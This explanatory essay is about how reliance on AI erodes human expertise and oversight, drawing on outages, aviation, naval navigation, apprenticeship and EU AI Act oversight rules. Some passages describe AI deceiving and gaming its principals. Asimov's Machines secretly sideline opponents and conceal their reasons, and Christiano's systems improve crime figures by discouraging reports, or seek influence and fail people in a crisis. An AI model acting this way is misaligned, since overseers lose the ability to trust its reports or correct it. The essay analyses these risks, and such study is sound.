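Students seem to have noticed the lack of junior jobs. According to National Student Clearinghouse figures from October 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% that autumn, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years the subject lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students. Fear of AI is an obvious explanation, but visas have also become harder to get, and a large share of the graduate students come from abroad. Some undergraduates may have switched to newer degrees such as data science, which official statistics often count separately. The subject recovered from a worse decline after the dot-com crash, when the number of American computing degrees fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009 before rising far above its old peak. Graduates had well-paid junior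 jobs to go to then, and it is uncertain whether they will again.

White-collar jobs in general have also become scarcer. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer of them than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. They found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly held back from hiring rather than laid people off. That pattern would fit either AI doing the work of new recruits or firms having hired too many people in 2021 and waiting for some to leave. April 2023 is very early for AI to have replaced many office workers, and the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued.

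More recent data are mixed. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that job openings rose in October 2026, led by finance and professional services, two sectors supposedly vulnerable to AI. But the hiring rate did not rise, and the figures do not show how many openings were for beginners.

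## Is the danger that the machine stops, or that it keeps running beyond human control?

A society with too few experts could be harmed in two ways. Its AI systems could fail, with nobody able to restore them or do their work. Or the systems could keep working, with nobody able to judge whether they were still doing the right thing or to change what they did. Forster wrote mainly about the first danger, while the AI researchers who cite him tend to worry more about the second. Precautions against one can make the other worse, since a backup that keeps an AI system running through any failure also makes it harder to switch off.

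### The morning three AI services failed

An AI failure would become a lasting catastrophe only if four conditions held together: people depended on the failed systems for necessities such as food, water or medical care; most of the systems failed at once; people had no other way to do the work; and they could no longer repair the systems before supplies ran out.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Some Grok services were affected for about three and a half hours, and ChatGPT had two bad periods, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude's problems lasted just under three hours. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone.

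The failures were probably connected. If each service were down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and failed independently, all three would be down together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about four seconds a year. That morning they overlapped for around half an hour. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners who use it. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error, and Xinhua found no confirmation of a shared cause. People who lost one service may also have switched to another and overloaded it.

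The other conditions mostly did not hold. The Slovenian magazine Monitor remarked in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. People had to write their own code for a morning. Lyon notes in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (2026) that Google's status page showed no fault in its Gemini models, though some users reported one. Engineers at Anthropic identified the cause within fifteen minutes but took much longer to repair it, and it is not clear how much they relied on AI. A company that could not repair its model without using that model would be in a much worse position.

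Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that the usual precaution, an account with a second AI company, was of little use that morning. He recommends keeping a weaker model on the firm's own computers and having staff try it beforehand. He also thinks three lost hours don't justify rebuilding anything, which seems right.

### What people do without AI

Nobody seems to have surveyed what users did during those hours. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up AI models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants fell back on search engines, which now felt like hard work, and on other people, whom they were embarrassed to bother. Some found those people more helpful than the AI. Participants also accepted lower standards,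 and one stopped trying to write perfect English to her professor.

Much of this is adaptation rather than lost skill, as Oh and colleagues argue. But some participants put tasks off until the four days were over, which works only if the AI comes back. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

A longer interruption came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity fell by 15.2% among developers new to the code-sharing site GitHub but did not change significantly among more experienced users. AI did far less of a programmer's work then, so the same ban would presumably hurt more people today.

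AI agents could bring the first condition closer. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* that a limited fault at OpenAI on 1 December 2026 affected both ordinary chats and Dots, its agents that act on a user's behalf. Suppose a supermarket chain leaves all its ordering to such agents. Customers wouldn't notice a three-hour outage, but after a week the shelves would be emptying. If the chain still employed people who knew the suppliers, they could order by phone. They would get some orders wrong, but people would eat. Otherwise, somebody would have to work out who supplies what while customers went hungry.

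Even then, engineers could probably restore the agents, because an AI model is a file that they can copy exactly, unlike a retired expert's knowledge. The loss would last only if something also disabled the chips, electricity or networks for longer than food and medicine hold out. A war or an enormous cyberattack might do that. An AI outage by itself seems unlikely to ruin a society permanently, though it could plausibly cause a month of severe disruption.

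### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is an early account of machines that keep running beyond human control. In 2052 four giant computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy, and war has disappeared. Earlier computers helped to design the Machines, and the roboticists no longer understand what they have made. Then small mistakes appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delay in building a canal.

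Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines' instructions. When he asks a Machine about the mistakes, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately. They are forbidden to harm people and have extended this rule to humanity. Having concluded that humanity needs them, they are quietly removing their opponents from positions of influence, and they hide the reason because people would resent it.

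Nothing breaks down in this story, and the Machines may well be right, but Byerley is horrified. He still holds his office, but he doesn't know what to order instead, and the Machines can allow for disobedience in their plans. Calvin replies that people never controlled their future, because economic forces and the climate did. Her argument is weaker than it sounds, because nothing conceals economic forces from the people who study them, so people have learned to soften recessions and prevent some famines.

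### Russell on enfeeblement

Enfeeblement is the loss of human ability and self-reliance through delegation to machines. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, illustrates it with Forster's story and imagines people as lotus eaters who grow weaker as machines take over managing civilisation. He would count this as a disaster even if the machines never failed.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Russell estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and ten years of learning each makes a trillion, though this is a rough guess because a great many died as small children. Russell argues that people learned because they had to. Schools, grades and Nobel prizes developed around that need, and he thinks they could decay very fast once it disappears. People still play chess for enjoyment,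 though computers have long played it better, but a hospital needs enough staff for its wards regardless of how many people enjoy the work.

Russell hopes developers can prevent this by building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such machines would have a reason to let people correct them or switch them off. Suppose one manages a reservoir and is deciding whether to release some water. It estimates a 60% chance that the release would do good worth 10 points and a 40% chance that it would do equal harm. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the machine first asks an engineer who always knows the right answer, she will allow good releases and block harmful ones, and the average rises to 6. If she is only guessing, she will block half of each, and the average falls to 1.

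In this example, asking the engineer is worthwhile only if she is right more than 60% of the time. So a machine built purely to get good results has less reason to defer to people as they become worse judges. Its designers could make it defer regardless, but then the safety of the people at the dam would depend on the guesses of whoever it defers to.

Russell also suggests that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces, because people don't want to become helpless in the long run. This is the most hopeful reply to the fear of enfeeblement, and the tutoring chatbot in the Turkish schools shows that withholding answers can at least prevent some of the harm. But Russell doubts that such refusals would last. Effort is tiring, so people may ask for machines that are slightly more helpful than is good for them, and then for slightly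 more help again. Preferences also change, and a machine that learns what people want by watching them may be watching people who want to be looked after partly because machines have always done so.

### Good results on paper

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a more active danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. A city can measure how many crimes people report and how safe they say they feel. At first, a system that improves these figures will probably reduce crime. As it becomes more capable, it may start discouraging reports and reassuring the public instead, because that is an easier way to improve the figures. Officials can correct the measure for a while, but each time they must see how the last correction went wrong. Christiano feared that people would eventually lose the ability to see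 this, while every figure still looked good.

He also described systems that seek influence because this helped them score well in training. Such systems might behave well until a war or natural disaster gave them a reason not to, and then many could fail people at once. Both dangers would then be present, because people would have lost control of systems they can't live without.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika explained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) why people might hand over control to AI even if they aren't lazy. If AI works faster than people, an organisation that waits for human decisions falls behind its rivals, so managers may give up control to keep pace. The people they replace then have little reason to learn the work and find it hard to come back. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Thomas Woodside,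 they treated this enfeeblement as one result of a wider race to deploy AI. If they are right, individual willpower won't prevent enfeeblement, because a manager who insists on doing the work herself may lose her customers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues turned these worries into a general argument about institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It needs no AI system that plots against people, and runs roughly as follows:

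1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will be able to do nearly everything they need people for, at lower cost.
3. Competition will push them to make the change.
4. Once they no longer need people, votes, laws and property rights will not be enough to keep them serving human interests.
5. Losses of influence in one area will weaken people in the others, until they can't recover.

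Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions respond to people because they need them. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building, and an automated army might have obeyed. Kulveit and his colleagues also point to states that are funded by oil instead of taxes and can ignore their citizens, but the evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Pensioners also fit the claim poorly, since few employers or armies need them, yet governments in rich democracies treat them with great care because they vote.

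The claim that AI can replace people across the whole economy is still a forecast, though a much more credible one than when the paper appeared. Programmers have handed most of their typing to AI, while nurses and plumbers have handed over very little. Competitive pressure is easier to observe. At the software company that set out to double its output, people came to review a much smaller share of the changes, without anyone having to decide that human review was unimportant. Governments can resist such pressure by requiring a human doctor or judge, as long as voters want them to and foreign rivals don't gain too much from doing without one.

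The argument depends most on the fourth claim, that formal rights would fail if people were no longer economically needed. The fifth claim is the most speculative. People could reverse a bad arrangement even at a late stage if their votes still counted and they knew what to ask for, and nobody has shown when they would lose both.

### Can people steer what they don't understand?

People already control institutions they understand poorly. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices double, and they can elect a government that changes the bank's instructions. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection to Christiano in 2019. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when agents know more than their employer, and Hanson saw little in their work to suggest that these problems become catastrophic when the agent is much cleverer.

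Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that this research settles little either way. Few of its models include an employer who is far less capable than the agent, and most assume a court will enforce the contract. Human institutions also have a safeguard that automated ones might lack. A central bank employs hundreds of people who buy food at the same prices as everyone else, and some of them would resign or talk to a journalist if the bank were deceiving the public.

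Personal AI advisers could provide a different safeguard. In response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that the scenario is plausible if developers learn to make each AI system do what its designers intend without much extra cost. People could then use such systems to look after their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. Competing advisers might be better still, since each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), two AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story, quoting from the text. People who were not allowed to read the story then answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without such help.

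That is encouraging, but each question had one correct answer, and the judges could trust that the quotations were real. Advisers trained on much the same data may also share a mistake, and then their debate won't expose it. People must also be able to act on good advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argued that critics tend to move the problem elsewhere. They expect the state to provide for workers who lose their wages, but don't explain what will keep the state responsive when it no longer needs those workers' taxes. An adviser could tell a redundant worker exactly how the government was neglecting her, but she would still have only one vote to influence it.

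The objection about advisers is strong against the idea that people would gradually become powerless without noticing, but much weaker if they notice and can't do anything about it.

### When is ignorance enough to cause harm?

In the supermarket that can't order food by hand, ignorance causes harm even though nobody intends it. Ignorance can also cause harm while a system is working. Suppose an AI system keeps every chemical on a water company's list below its legal limit, and a factory upstream starts to release one that isn't on the list. A good system might notice and recommend an expensive new filter. Somebody at the company still has to decide whether the filter is worth the money, and a manager who knows nothing about water may well say no.

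Public ignorance of these systems isn't enough to cause disempowerment. If AI systems and their owners served everyone's interests, a public that understood nothing could live comfortably, although Russell would still object to the loss of purpose and autonomy. For the systems to work against the public, either the AI must have goals its developers didn't intend, or its owners must have interests that conflict with other people's. For example, a government with automated police can ignore its citizens even when the AI does exactly what the government asks.

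Ignorance makes both problems harder to detect, and interpretability research might help people spot unintended aims. But even a citizen who understood the automated police perfectly could not stop them without a court that could order them to stand down and someone with the authority and means to switch them off.

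## What keeps understanding alive, and what does it cost?

Anyone with the authority to switch a system off has to know when to do it, and somebody has to be able to do the system's work afterwards. People keep these abilities by practising, which takes time and money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Flying by hand

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found a rise in errors during manual flying, and in 2013 its non-binding *Manual Flight Operations* urged airlines to promote flying by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), also non-binding, suggests that pilots should sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights.

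Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and found that their steering had mostly held up, even without much practice. The study counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, so it could have missed smaller declines. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. They lost track of their position without a map display, and they missed faulty instruments after the researchers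 secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Pilots who steer by hand while following a computer's directions may therefore get little practice at the mental skills, which fade more than steering does.

Practising manual flying on passenger flights carries some risk. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious than the American advice and recommends that airlines consider traffic, weather and workload first. Simulators avoid the risk, but they are expensive and take pilots away from paying flights. Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough, and the FAA advises against fixed quotas that lack scientific support.

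### Three hours of celestial navigation

Sailors once found their position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching this in 2006. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack electronic navigation. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the new course included three hours on the subject. *Naval Academy Reinstates Celestial Navigation* (Military Times, 2015) notes that this won't make students skilled with a sextant, but they will at least know what they would need to learn.

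Skill in celestial navigation takes practice at sea, and since 2015 the Navy has required every ship to do a daily exercise in it. Walter O'Donnell, who teaches ships' navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025, *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*). Most admitted that the exercise was the first duty they dropped when they had too much administrative work.

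The Navy has since lengthened its navigators' course from five weeks to seven, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). In it, O'Donnell argues that people who start with paper charts are more likely to notice when an electronic display looks wrong. If he is right, the training is useful even without a GPS failure.

It also helped that other people had kept the skill. In gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, an officer on the USS Benfold admits to being rusty and describes asking four visiting cadets to help the crew sail from Japan to Guam without GPS. On the first night they fixed the ship's position to within five nautical miles.

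### Learning beside someone who knows how

Much tacit knowledge disappears unless generations of workers overlap. At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters build new copies of the main buildings every twenty years, and other craftspeople remake the treasures inside. A carpenter can help with one rebuilding in his twenties, lead the next in his forties and advise on a third in his sixties. The custom dates from 690, and the latest rebuilding was in 2013.

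Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding at Ise for more than a century, and historians think some details of the buildings changed. The carpenters who resumed it had presumably kept in practice on other buildings. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than $500 million. People fund the work for religious reasons, and the preserved skills are a by-product.

The sociologist Harry Collins found better evidence that personal contact matters. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

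Most employers could get the same benefit more cheaply by hiring a successor some months before an expert retires, or by taking on apprentices. In surveys from around 2000, the average German firm lost money on an apprentice during training, while the average Swiss firm roughly broke even, largely because Swiss apprentices spent more time on productive work. AI could make apprenticeships more expensive, since it is good at many of the simple office tasks that beginners do to offset the cost of training them.

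### What an archive leaves out

In 2020 GitHub stored a copy of its active public projects in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The Arctic Code Vault holds 21 terabytes of data on 186 reels of film, which should last for centuries, along with a guide for readers who may know nothing about computers. The vault is a cheap precaution against losing the code itself.

But the vault contains only the version of each project that was current when it was archived, without the history of changes. The maintainer of xz needed that project's history to find the attacker's work. The vault also can't store the machines that run the code or what the programmers never wrote down. Nobody has had to rebuild anything from it, so its usefulness is untested.

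Archives also need maintenance. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs that needed a special player. By 2002 hardly any players still worked, and researchers had to write software to imitate one. A firm should occasionally have somebody restore a system from its records to check that they are still usable.

### Switching the automation off

Records and practised staff may not be enough if they have never had to work together without the usual tools. In February 2022 the crew of the USS Essex switched off the electronic navigation displays on the bridge and sailed 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by sextant and paper chart. They were five miles off course on the first day, stayed within two miles after that and arrived on time. Sailors elsewhere on the ship tracked its position by GPS and had orders to step in if it strayed ten miles off course.

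O'Donnell and Caroline Chlaupek, then the ship's navigator, each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. Calculating positions by hand took three or four of those hours. Twice, clouds kept them from getting a position for more than 15 hours. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* adds that the crew had been practising since the start of the deployment, so an unprepared crew would probably do worse.

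Companies sometimes face this test unplanned. In 2019, ransomware locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars even though some plants kept running by hand, reportedly with help from retired workers who remembered how. In twenty years, there may be no retired workers with that knowledge.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. A firm has to identify alternatives, work out how to transfer its data, and test and review the plan. Such a plan would have helped AccComp, because someone would have had to list what the old program did before the firm gave it up.

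Exit plans are meant for cases where a supplier goes bankrupt or becomes unacceptable. Changing suppliers can take months, so the plans are little use in an outage that lasts a morning. The law also doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work without a computer. Making a change of supplier feasible costs money, because the firm may have to avoid its current supplier's most convenient features or pay for a second system. Few large banks, if any, have had to leave a major cloud provider in a hurry, so it is hard to tell how well the plans would work.

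### Can the law require a competent overseer?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule it, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exam marking, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use when the duty takes effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The fraud model that checked the train passenger's payment will probably never be covered, because the list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection.

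An overseer can have a stop button and still not know when to press it. Another article of the Act requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it does not require overseers to keep practising the underlying task. This is a serious gap if, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the task without AI, and record their own opinion before they see the AI's. They also suggest that employers plant known errors in the AI's output and send overseers who miss them for a break or retraining. They did not test these ideas, but there is evidence from other research for planting errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and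 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert.

Unaided practice may take little extra time. Suppose a radiologist needs 20 minutes to read a scan alone and 10 with AI. If she reads every tenth scan alone, the average rises from 10 minutes to 11, so the hospital keeps nine-tenths of the time it saved. Planting errors has other drawbacks: it is a form of workplace surveillance, and somebody has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient. If the AI becomes much more accurate than even a well-practised radiologist, her corrections may do more harm than good, and it would be better to have her check a sample of the AI's work afterwards.

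### Software that people can still read

In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Google, Microsoft and other companies then pledged at least $100,000 a year each to a fund for neglected software, which paid two developers to work on OpenSSL full time. Nobody can show how many flaws this prevented, but two salaries are a small price for code that so many businesses use. If someone had been paid to help maintain xz, its maintainer would have been under less pressure to accept help from a stranger.

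Even a well-paid maintainer can't read everything that AI writes. She could instead read a formal specification, which describes mathematically what a program must do, so that a computer can check a design against it. In 2015 Amazon engineers reported that such checks had found a fault in DynamoDB, the database at the centre of the 2025 outage, that appeared only after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Their colleagues had learned the method in two or three weeks. The wholesaler with the missing invoices needed only a one-line specification requiring later orders to have higher numbers.

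But somebody has to think of that line. The 2025 outage came from the kind of unlucky timing that these checks are good at finding, so they evidently did not protect every part of the system.

Proving that finished code matches its specification used to be extremely laborious. In 2009, Australian researchers announced such a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, which had taken them about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI has surely made this much less laborious, since it can now write enormous proofs.

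### Which skills are worth keeping?

No society has the resources to apply these measures to every skill. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) worry less about the loss of skills itself than about people delegating to AI without deciding what they should still judge for themselves. Four questions can help with that decision. The table applies them to restarting an electricity grid after a total blackout and to taking shorthand, which recording and automatic transcription have largely replaced.

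| Question | Restarting a grid | Taking shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be if the machine failed and nobody had the skill? | Water, phones and hospitals would fail within days | Some meetings would have poor notes |
| How long would relearning take? | Probably years, and people could not wait | Months, but people could wait |
| Is there a fallback that would still work? | Neighbouring grids, unless they are down too | Longhand, typing or another recorder |
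| Do people need the skill to check the machine? | Yes, to judge whether its next step is safe | No, they can listen to the recording |

Most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, then reconnect lines and customers in small blocks so that demand doesn't exceed supply. American rules require each station that can start this way to be tested at least once every three years. The country needs only enough well-drilled operators to cover every shift, and the public doesn't have to understand the process.

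So little depends on shorthand that a few historians who can read old notebooks are enough, even though the skill takes a long time to learn.

The fourth question matters even if the machine never stops, since people such as AccComp's accountants remain legally responsible for its results. Celestial navigation falls in between. A warship may lose GPS just when it most needs to know its position, so having a few people on board who have practised it makes sense, but the case for training every officer is weak.

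### Why firms spend too little

Even when a skill is clearly worth keeping, the firm that would have to pay for it may not benefit enough to do so. Suppose an emergency team costs a water company £300,000 a year. Each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the company £10 million and its customers another £50 million, and the team could prevent all of that damage. On average the team saves £600,000 a year, twice what it costs. But only £100,000 of this goes to the company, which would be £200,000 a year better off without the team. The benefit to customers is an externality, like the one that stops programmers from posting their questions in public.

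The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s that an employer has little reason to pay for training in skills that are equally useful to its competitors, because they can hire the worker once she has learned them. She can pay for the training herself by accepting low wages, but not everyone can afford to. Managers also find it hard to defend spending on a team when its success means that nothing goes wrong.

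Governments can make companies pay for the harm they cause, but a bankrupt company can't pay, and a water company's customers would rather have water than compensation. Governments can also tax employers to fund training. Britain introduced a levy on large employers in 2017 to pay for apprenticeships, and in the following year the number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter. Some employers spent the money on courses for existing staff.

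Rules may work better if inspectors test the skill itself. Many navigators skipped the US Navy's daily exercise even though it was compulsory. An inspector who asks a water company's staff to run one pumping station by hand for an afternoon will learn more than one who reads the emergency plan, although the visit will cost more and the company will probably object.
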